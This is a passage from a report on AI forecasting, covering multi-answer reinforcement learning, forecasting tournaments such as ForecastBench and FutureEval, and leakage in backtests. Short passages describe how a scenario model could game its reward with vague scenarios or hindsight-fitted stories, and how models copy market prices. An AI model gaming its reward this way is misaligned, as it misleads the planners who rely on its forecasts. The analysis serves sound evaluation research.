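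Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 38% of the loss on short programming problems and 83% on tests of following instructions. Switching off the model's visible reasoning did not restore the variety. A planner who asks an ordinary chatbot for scenarios is therefore probably using a model that lost much of its variety before anyone trained it to forecast.

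### Multi-Answer Reinforcement Learning

The most direct remedy is to reward the model for its whole set of answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, March 2026; later presented at a conference as *Escaping the Mode*) describes a method for this called Multi-Answer Reinforcement Learning. The model reasons about all the candidates in one passage, then writes exactly *K* different answers, each between its own numbered tags. In one version, it also gives a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer.

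The basic reward is the number of listed answers that are right. If only one answer can be right, the set gets one point for including it. A set that contains a duplicate gets no points, so the model cannot increase its reward by repeating an answer.

The version with confidences subtracts the average Brier score of the list:

reward = number of right answers − (1/*K*) × Σ(*qᵢ* − *xᵢ*)²

Here *qᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is not. In the example with three futures, if the model lists the first two with confidences of 0.5 and 0.3, its reward is 0.83 if the first happens, 0.63 if the second does and −0.17 if the third does, which averages 0.57. With honest confidences, the average is 0.495 for listing the first and third, and 0.315 for listing the second and third. The average reward is therefore highest when the model lists the most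 likely answers and gives honest probabilities. When only one answer can be right, the confidences may add up to less than one, which leaves some probability for an answer the model did not list.

Puri and colleagues did not divide rewards by their standard deviation, because doing so distorts probability forecasts. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*, also caution that when several answers are right, normalising rewards can amplify a few early successes and suppress the rest.

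The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to give three answers to each problem in three kinds of task. The medical cases describe a patient's symptoms and history and have several correct diagnoses. The trivia questions have one right answer, but the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it. The third kind of task was short programming problems. The figures below are for the version in which the model gives answers without confidences.

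| Measure | Trained for one answer, run three times | Trained for one answer, asked for three | Trained for a set of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: set score | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Medical: top answer right | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Trivia: set score | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Trivia: top answer right | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Programming: set score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Programming: top answer right | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

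The model trained to give a set of answers had the best set score on all three tasks. The single-answer model scored lower, even when asked for a list. When both models gave 30 diagnoses per case, the set-trained model produced about eight different ones and the single-answer model about four. The set-trained model also used far fewer words, because it did not repeat its reasoning for each answer.

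Training for several answers made the top answer less accurate on the medical cases. Accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42, and from 0.55 to 0.43 in the version with confidences. This may be partly because the basic reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so the model gains nothing by putting the best one first. The single-answer model's accuracy also fell to 0.42 when it was asked for a list, which suggests that listing answers itself lowers accuracy. Top-answer accuracy did not fall on trivia, and it improved on programming.

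Puri and colleagues call the set score coverage and define it as the share of the listed answers that are right, but the programming figures above 1 must be counts. The medical figures are also hard to read as shares. If 79% of the listed diagnoses were right but the first was right only 42% of the time, the other two would have to be right almost always. Either the medical figures are counts too, or the top answer had to meet a stricter standard.

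On either reading, the score does not measure how many of the relevant possibilities the model's list includes, which is the coverage that matters for foresight. In one published example, the accepted list for a patient who was coughing up blood had nine diagnoses. The model offered pneumonia and tuberculosis, which were on the list, and pulmonary embolism, which was not. It missed the other seven accepted diagnoses, including a possible heart attack. The version with confidences gave the same three answers and assigned its highest confidence, 0.45, to the embolism.

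The model's confidences were well calibrated on the medical cases as a whole but poorly calibrated on trivia. On trivia, its three confidences tended to add up to one, as though the right answer had to be among the three it listed, but its lists contained the right answer less than 30% of the time. A planning team would want to avoid the same mistake of assuming, without saying so, that its scenarios cover every possibility.

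### Learning from many runs of the same situation

*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to generating scenarios. Its 4-billion-parameter model lists ways other people might respond to a proposed action, up to a fixed number, and gives each one a probability and a likely result. For example, a seller can ask $90, which the buyer accepts 60% of the time, or $80, which the buyer accepts 90% of the time. A model that predicts only the most likely response would predict a sale at either price, which makes $90 look better. When refusals are included, asking $90 earns $54 on average and asking $80 earns $72.

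To get the training data, Pham and colleagues saved a simulated conversation at one point and ran it forward 50 times with the same action. They grouped similar responses and used the size of each group as its probability. The reward then combines five measures:

- how well the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the runs (35%)
- how accurately the model predicts the results (30%)
- what share of the actual responses the list covers (20%)
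- how much of the predicted probability falls on responses that did occur (10%)
- how different the listed responses are from one another (5%)

In simulated negotiations, buyers who used the model's predictions scored 273 on average, compared with 206 for those who used a single predicted future. Averaging 30 separately sampled futures gave 256. Buyers who used a version of the model that had only learned to imitate the training examples scored 261, so most of the gain came before reinforcement learning.

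This reward is so informative because it draws on 50 runs, and a 20% possibility occurs in about ten of them. Real history happens only once and leaves no record of what else could have happened.

### Different answers in different roles, or in the right proportions

Two other methods train a model to give varied answers separately instead of in one list. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which instructs the same model to answer as role 1 through role 6. It rewards each role's answer for quality and adds a bonus that grows with the answer's difference in meaning from the most similar of the other five. An answer earns the bonus only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Without the role instruction, the model gives one ordinary answer.

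Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades after training, up from about 18 before. Variety also rose sharply on a test of proposing scientific hypotheses, though quality dropped slightly. It hardly rose on a test of proposing new research papers. The threshold was essential, because accuracy under the numbered roles collapsed when the model was rewarded for diversity alone. The training also had to penalise long-windedness and switching languages, which can make answers look more different without improving them.

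Measured diversity can be shallow even in the successful examples. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, the six roles gave that title and five new ones, but four of the new ones had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

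MoDA makes answers differ but does not control how often each one appears. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) train models to give each answer with the intended frequency. A small model they tested could correctly describe a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, but when asked to toss the coin, it put a 68% probability on heads. Giving a whole group of tosses a single score does not help, because every toss then has the same reward and so an advantage of zero. Arabi and colleagues therefore give each attempt its own reward, equal to twice the difference between its answer's target probability and the share of the other attempts that gave that answer.

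In the example of the three futures, suppose that eight of eleven attempts name the first, two name the second and one names the third. Each attempt that names the first agrees with seven of the other ten, so it earns 2 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.4. Each attempt that names the second earns 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = +0.4, and the one that names the third also earns +0.4. Training therefore shifts the model away from the overused answer. After training, the probability of heads in the coin example fell to 4%. The excess error fell by 36% on types of distribution that the model had not practised, and the model's general abilities barely changed.

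This method needs the correct probabilities in advance, and nobody knows them for events over the next ten years. If a model gives some future a 20% chance, the method could train it to include that future in about a fifth of its scenarios, but it can't determine whether 20% is right. MoDA doesn't need the probabilities, but it doesn't show which of its six answers deserve attention.

### How much of the human range do models reach?

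A set of answers can look varied and still leave out much of what people would think of. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (August 2026), Yang, Wenger and So measured this by comparing models with people on three creative tasks: uses for a rope, lists of ten unrelated words, and short Harry Potter stories. They converted each answer into coordinates that represent its meaning, and counted a human answer as covered if at least one model answer lay close to it. They used a second group of human answers of the same size as the benchmark.

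They tested five open models, each at two levels of randomness, which made ten configurations.

| Task | Covered by other humans | Best configuration | Average configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 89% | 62% | 35% |
| Ten unrelated words | 89% | 67% | 39% |
| Harry Potter stories | 89% | 55% | 47% |

Every configuration covered less than the other humans did. Larger models had no consistent advantage. At the more random setting, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model covered less than the 7-billion-parameter version on all three tasks. More randomness increased coverage, from 21% to 50% for the rope, but also produced more answers unlike any a person had written. When the models were pooled, each added model increased coverage by less, and the whole pool contained more answers than the human benchmark but still covered less.

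The gap was widest for unusual human answers. The fan fiction passages that a model missed were more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books and to have fragmentary prose. This is worrying for foresight because weak signals also tend to be at the edge of what people are discussing.

This evidence is limited because all five models were fairly small and none of the tasks involved judging the future. The human stories were also excerpts written for a fan site, while the models wrote complete stories on request, which could account for some of the difference. Still, a planning team should not assume that asking several models gives it several independent views. The same concern applies to business advice. Adding a few more people might widen the range of views more than adding models would.

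### How a reward for scenarios could work

None of these experiments trained a model to write sets of scenarios and scored them against real events. The following design is an illustration that combines parts of them:

1. As in the forecasting experiments, the researchers freeze a news archive at a past date.
2. The model reads the archive and writes up to five scenarios on a topic, such as the supply of a metal over the next year. Each scenario consists of claims that someone could check, and has a probability. Any probability left over goes to "something else".
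3. A separate model reads the later news and decides whether the actual course of events matches any of the scenarios.
4. The set earns one point for a match, loses points for badly calibrated probabilities, and pays a fixed cost for each scenario. Duplicates bring a further penalty.

The penalty per scenario matters more than it may seem to. This table applies two possible penalties to the three futures, without the calibration term.

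| Scenarios listed | Chance of a match | Average reward at a cost of 0.10 each | Average reward at a cost of 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All three | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

A scenario is worth adding only if its probability is higher than the penalty for adding it. With a penalty of 0.25, the model learns to leave out the future with a 20% chance, and even with a penalty of 0.10 it would leave out a disaster with a 5% chance. Planners often care most about unlikely disasters. The researchers could award more points for matching a scenario with serious consequences, but they would have to set those points before knowing what happened.

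Duplicates are harder to catch in scenarios than in diagnoses, because the same story can be told in different words. Measuring similarity of meaning, as MoDA does, only partly solves this. Yang and colleagues had people and language models check pairs of stories that counted as close, and the judges found that only 32% of the pairs clearly shared an event. Pham and colleagues sort responses by the type of action before comparing the wording, and a reward for scenarios could similarly compare who does what.

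The easiest way to exploit the reward would be to write vague scenarios. "Pressure on supply grows, and governments and companies respond" would match almost any year. Listed alone, it would earn about 0.75 after the 0.25 deduction, far more than the best honest set in the table. The Brier score would not penalise this, because a model that gives a near-certain statement a probability of 0.99 is well calibrated. One defence is to show the judge what really happened alongside nine plausible invented alternatives, and reward the scenario only if it helps the judge pick out the real one. The vague scenario would earn nothing because it fits all ten equally well.

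*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that training on known outcomes may encourage explanations that fit the result instead of beliefs that the evidence supported at the time. A scenario model rewarded this way could learn to tell convincing stories that lead to whatever happened during the training period.

If the scenarios are very specific, a strict judge could reject a useful one over a single wrong detail. Shell's planners would have received no credit, because the oil disruption came two years earlier than in their scenarios. Partial credit for each correct claim would help, but the model could then pad its scenarios with safe claims. To prevent that, the researchers could score each claim by how much it improves on a forecast based on historical frequency, but the scenario would then be little more than a set of point forecasts.

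## Live tournaments between AI systems and human forecasters

Most of the experiments described so far tested models on past events, so the researchers had to make sure that no model had read about the outcomes. Live tournaments avoid this problem by asking about future events.

Testers can't easily rule out that a model has memorised the answers to questions about the past. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but the date can be wrong, and later stages of training can add newer facts. Web searches can also reveal the answer. Live questions are about future events, so there is no answer to look up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that models can't have seen the answers in training for the same reason.

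*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four AI systems' forecasts of all 104 matches in the tournament. Before each match, every system searched the web for evidence, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet of $100.

Results from live questions arrive weeks or months after the forecasts, when developers may already have replaced the models. A system can also still copy somebody else's forecast, and much of the dispute over the results is about copying.

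### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is the only AI forecasting benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The institute runs the contest itself. Each round has 500 questions, half of each kind:

- Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people are already betting on the answer or estimating it. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.
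- Dataset questions come from a program that fills in templates using public data, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes.

The organisers choose the market questions ten days before forecasts are due, and the prompt includes the market price on that day.

There are three leaderboards. The claims about superforecasters refer to the tournament leaderboard, where teams can use any tools, extra training or combination of models. The baseline leaderboard covers models that forecast without the market price. The preliminary leaderboard ranks systems on dataset questions alone, usually about ten days after they enter. A system has to wait 50 days to appear on the tournament leaderboard, because rankings based on a few early results change too much.

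The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. Comparing ordinary Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier set, so the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score. For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, this estimate is the market's squared error on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed these scores from the contest's public code and data. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. A negative score means they did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well the forecasters did.

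The institute then adds back the average difficulty of all the questions and converts the result to a scale called the Brier Index:

index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

On this scale, always answering 0.5 scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. For the superforecasters in August 2026, the sum was −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which gives 75.6. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that their index in April was 80.3, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. The superforecasters' index fell because the questions added since April were harder on average. Their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. A system's index can therefore be compared with the superforecasters' index only on the same date.

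### The July 2026 result

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected from the narrowing gap that the two would meet in late 2026. On 16 July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

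The claim is based on p-values, which here give the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a gap real.

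However, a high p-value does not show that two forecasters are equally good, because there may be too few results to tell them apart. Market questions make up half of the overall score, and the superforecasters had only 57 that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than AI being ahead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test because they often call for judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often things happen. The lead was small, though. In August, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, and the margin of error on each was more than three times the difference. The evidence was stronger on dataset questions, where 17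 entries ranked ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

The result also covers only a short horizon. Cassi's entry is dated 10 May 2026, so any forecast that counted by 16 July must have resolved within about ten weeks. The comparison doesn't show how the system would do on a question about 2030.

### Cassi's pipeline and other scaffolds

The systems at the top of the leaderboards are usually more than a single model answering a single prompt. They have a scaffold, a program that makes the model search, split up the question, forecast repeatedly and combine the results. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe how Cassi's worked in an earlier round:

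1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves current information from the web and discards whatever is out of date or beside the point.
3. Several models make their own forecasts. In that round they were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces a final forecast.
5. On market questions, the system compares this forecast with the market price. If the two are far apart, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

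The last step improved Cassi's Brier score by almost 0.01. At the time, the gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters was 0.017, so a good part of the system's strength on these questions came from checking its answer against other people's. By July, Cassi had improved how the system gathers and organises information but had kept much the same overall design.

In the same earlier round, xAI tied with Cassi using a far simpler scaffold. It gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and standard search and programming tools, had it forecast eight times, and averaged the answers.

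Scaffolding still seems to help. *FutureEval*, Metaculus' overview of its AI contests, estimates that good scaffolding is worth around nine months of progress in the underlying models, though only for a model that is already strong. Winning bots used about 1.7 separate research sources on average, while the others used about one. This is only a correlation, since people who build better bots may also tend to add more sources.

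### The age of the human baseline

A week after the announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the contest compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human score. That score comes from one exercise in July 2024, in which 39 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives, and earlier randomised trials found that teams beat individuals.

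The institute had already listed the old baseline among its caveats, and the difficulty adjustment is meant to deal with it. In simulations, rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had an unlucky mix of market questions, and found that correcting for the mix would barely change their score. The human score is the median of a group, which usually beats most of the group's members. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October post argued that comparing this median with a single model was unfair, though Cassi's system is now a group of models too.

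None of this shows how superforecasters would do today. Many top forecasters now use AI for research, so a new human score might be higher than the old one. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another complaint from superforecasters, that AI developers get multiple attempts. If a company enters several versions of a system, the best version's rank will be partly due to luck.

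The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 that would settle part of the argument, but it had published no results by early December. Alexander (2026) had recently talked to people at the institute and was still citing the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November. Good Judgment expects another one-off exercise to go out of date as the first did.

### Do AI systems know more than the market?

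The other objection is that an AI system can get a respectable score by repeating the market price that participants see. At least one model, GPT-4.5, came close to doing this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

In August 2026, Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries on ForecastBench's market questions beat the market price. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two entries, Cassi's (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), were significantly better. Luck alone would produce about two such results. But Dominus mentioned these two separately because other people had already singled them out, so the result is probably more than luck.

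The scores compare each forecast with the market price on the day the forecast was due, which is ten days newer than the price participants were shown. Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the older price, but the newer one was a little harder to beat. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so a participant who copied the older price exactly would count as worse than the market. Dominus also calculated that copying the older price would earn 70.9 on the Brier Index. Three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no higher. Cassi's entry scored 5.7 points above 70.9, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 above it.

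These findings are consistent with the July announcement, because two forecasters can be equally good without either clearly beating the market. The superforecasters also saw the market price, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Using a good, freely available estimate is sensible, and the institute had already disclosed how much the price helps models.

The more important finding for strategic foresight is that some models did badly without a market price. The institute ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. With it, they typically scored 68.1, which is less than they would have scored by copying the price. Without it, they scored 51.5, hardly better than answering 0.5 every time. These models lacked the research tools that the leading systems have, so the figures overstate the problem for a system like Cassi's. The problem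 still matters because strategic questions, such as how much traffic a proposed port can expect in 2045, rarely have an active market.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) analysed 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that leading models added almost no information to a market price, and that larger models added no more than smaller ones. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market in the low 90s, and the AI below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but one correct forecast is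 weak evidence of better judgment when all three thought a cut was likely.

### FutureEval

Metaculus's FutureEval contest avoids both problems fairly well. People and bots answer the same questions within the same few days, and the bots can't see the people's forecasts. The human team consists of ten Pros, forecasters whom Metaculus picks for their record and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

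Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 contest, in which a new question opened every two hours and stayed open to the bots for an hour and a half. The contest had 173 bots and 297 questions, 99 of which the Pros also answered. The Pros had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts, and could discuss them in the comments. These conditions were closer to how superforecasters normally work than those of the 2024 exercise.

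Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer, and the top ten became the bot team. If it had ranked them on the questions used for the comparison, the team would have included some bots that had just been lucky on those questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

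score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

The bots' score against the Pros is the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. If an event happens and the bots gave it 60% while the Pros gave it 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15.4. If the probabilities are swapped, the bots score +15.4. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

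| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the p-value) |

In Q2 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so the gap is very weak evidence of which team was better. The change since spring was also too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784). The bots did worse in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, then nearly caught up with the Pros within a year.

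The best individual people were still ahead of the bots. In the summer contest, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. That is impressive given that there were 274 bots, any of which might have come first by luck. In spring, though, nine Pros had beaten every bot. The teams may have been level, even though the top individuals were not, partly because combining forecasts helped the bots more. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

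Larger teams of bots did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. Combining forecasts cancels out errors only when the forecasters' errors differ, and adding weak bots pulls the median towards mistakes that many of them share. Planners who want several AI forecasts would do better to choose a few good systems than to use as many as possible.

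Results by question type are less certain because there were few questions of each type. In spring, the bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and further behind on multiple-choice ones (−5.02), but ahead on questions that asked for a number (+3.47). The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros' wins, so the two groups were almost even on average.

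FutureEval also gives some idea of what makes a bot forecast well. Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same basic prompt and different models. In all eight comparisons between two settings of the same model, the version that reasoned for longer did better. Changing the search service made no clear difference. The best of these simple bots finished 18th out of 173, whereas a year earlier the best had come second out of 96. The scaffolds in more elaborate bots seem to help more than they used to.

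### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, human or AI, and has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

Bots did better still in the summer Cup. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives the standings on 20 August, when the contest was still running:

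| Place | Forecaster | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | Human | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Human | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places in the Cup. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close. Still, de Neufville says results like these are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. With only fifty questions, luck can greatly affect the rankings, and because anyone can enter, the people in the Cup are not a fixed team like the Pros.

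A high rank in the Cup can also be misleading. In spring, one of Metaculus's own simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks it against only the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and it was 33rd there too. Everyone who beat it was therefore in that group, while most of the people below it had answered fewer questions. The contest adds up points, which helps a bot because it can keep answering questions throughout.

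### Which parts of strategic foresight do the contests measure?

| Contest | Question types | Typical horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, market questions | Yes-or-no questions from forecasting sites | Up to about ten weeks for Cassi's July result |
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | Yes-or-no questions generated from public data | From about ten days; up to about ten weeks for Cassi's July result |
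| FutureEval, spring 2026 | 56% yes-or-no, 31% numeric, 13% multiple-choice | Days to about four months |
| Metaculus Cup | About fifty questions on public events, such as elections | Within the season |
| Ding and colleagues' World Cup test | Win, draw or loss | Until the match ended |

These contests measure how well a system finds evidence and turns it into a probability. Both skills are useful to planners, and AI systems now have an advantage in finding evidence. De Neufville says a model can do a person's week of research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A company could use the same ability to monitor far more sources than its staff could read, if it knew what to look for.

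The contests do not test whether a system can work out what to look for, because the questions are chosen before any competitor starts work. ForecastBench takes its market questions from forecasting sites and uses a program to generate the rest from templates. Metaculus supplies the questions for its own contests. A tournament on the oil price would not have given Shell's planners credit for asking whether producers had any reason to keep raising output.

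Many of the questions asked are nearly settled. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and two-thirds of FutureEval's yes-or-no questions in spring resolved "no". Forecasters who expect little to change do well on such questions, as they do on the short-term questions used in training, but that assumption is much riskier over ten years. Metaculus's standard prompt for its bots includes the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time".

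The prompt also asks each bot to describe a scenario in which the answer is yes and another in which it is no. That is a small amount of scenario building, but only the final probability earns points, so a bot could write two dull or implausible scenarios and still win. It also earns nothing for stating an assumption that its forecast depends on. Multiple-choice questions, like those used to train AlphaBet, list the options in advance.

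Decision-makers also often ask conditional questions, such as how the likely results of two policies compare. Alexander reports that no one has yet shown that AI systems' success on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones.

Some of these gaps would be easier to close than others. Good Judgment has proposed a new contest for people and AI systems with continual updating, a mix of time horizons, and topics nominated by decision-makers. Its questions would probably be more useful to planners than questions such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo. But people would still choose the questions, so a system couldn't show that it was good at noticing what everyone else had missed.

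## Tests on past events and models with old knowledge

A ten-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2036. A backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date, seems to remove the wait. A researcher could give a model newspapers from 2016, ask about the following ten years, and score the answers the same afternoon. The researcher could then repeat the test from 2006 and 1996, and with every new model. Live questions, which ask about events that haven't happened yet, are safer but require the full wait.

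Tests on past events are vulnerable to leakage, which happens when information from after the forecast date reaches the model through its training data or its searches. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe many ways this can happen, and they therefore urge caution about claims that models match human forecasters. They show that the tests behind those claims often let models score well without forecasting, though they do not prove any of the claims false.

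### How the outcome gets into the test

A model trained on text from 2025 has read countless accounts of the pandemic, so if it "forecasts" one from 2016, that is no evidence of foresight. Asking only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff limits the horizon to months, and even then the stated date can be wrong. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to 15 November. (It could have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit.)

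*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions to see whether they could ignore everything they had learned after a certain date when told to. Without that instruction, the models did much better on questions whose answers they could have read than on later questions. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also looked at questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's Brier score on these was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that resolved after both models' cutoffs (0.21 against 0.23).

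Reading the model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. Among models trained to reason at length, almost 99% of the written reasoning did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed only a third of the gap, probably because models have read so much about those events. The same doubt applies to tests of scenarios, such as Polyscene's replay from 2021.

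Web searches restricted to pages from before a certain date can also return later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, looked up 393 resolved Metaculus questions with Google's date filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023.

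On 93 questions for which the search had found the answer, an open model scored 0.242 when it read only pages without leaks and 0.108 when it read the pages with the worst leaks. Leaks were more common for older questions, with later information in 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 27% for 2025. A search set to 2016 would presumably return an even higher share of pages with leaks.

Search rankings can also reflect later events, even when the pages haven't changed. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, a year before the pandemic, the results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominently. This is only a hint for a point forecast, but it would ruin a test of scanning. The task in scanning is to pick out the few signals that matter, and the search engine would already have done that with hindsight.

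The questions themselves can also give away the answer, because people who write them after the event tend to choose from what made the news. One dataset includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, and even weak classifiers could use such clues to get over 80% of them right.

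Using questions that people asked at the time does not fully solve this. Suppose that in 2021 someone wrote 100 questions asking whether various wars, discoveries and bankruptcies would happen before 2036, and that 30 of them will happen, at a steady pace. By 2026, about ten have happened and resolved "yes". None can resolve "no" until 2036, so a backtest on the resolved questions contains only "yes" answers. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the correct forecast of 30% gets 0.49 and an overconfident 99% gets almost zero.

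*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) documents this bias in Metaculus data and warns that it is hard to eliminate. Paleka and colleagues found questions of this kind in two published benchmarks, making up at least 3.8% of one and 10% of the other. Their remedy is to use only questions for which researchers could already have confirmed any possible answer. For a ten-year backtest, that means questions whose deadlines have passed.

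A backtest with none of these faults would still cover only one course of history. A system that assumed the right winner of the 2024 presidential election would do well on many questions about 2025, and would look more skilful than a system that gave odds that reflected the uncertainty. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods to expose lucky bets. This is easy for one-month forecasts but harder for ten-year forecasts, because even a century of data contains only ten separate decades.

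### Hindcast

Like Forecast-Dojo, *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives models a fixed archive to search instead of the live web. The archive contains about 18 million Reddit posts and comments dated from January 2024 to January 2026. The system, released in July 2026, asks models each resolved Polymarket question as of a past date and hides everything written from then on. The researchers score the forecast against the outcome and can also compare it with the market price on that date.

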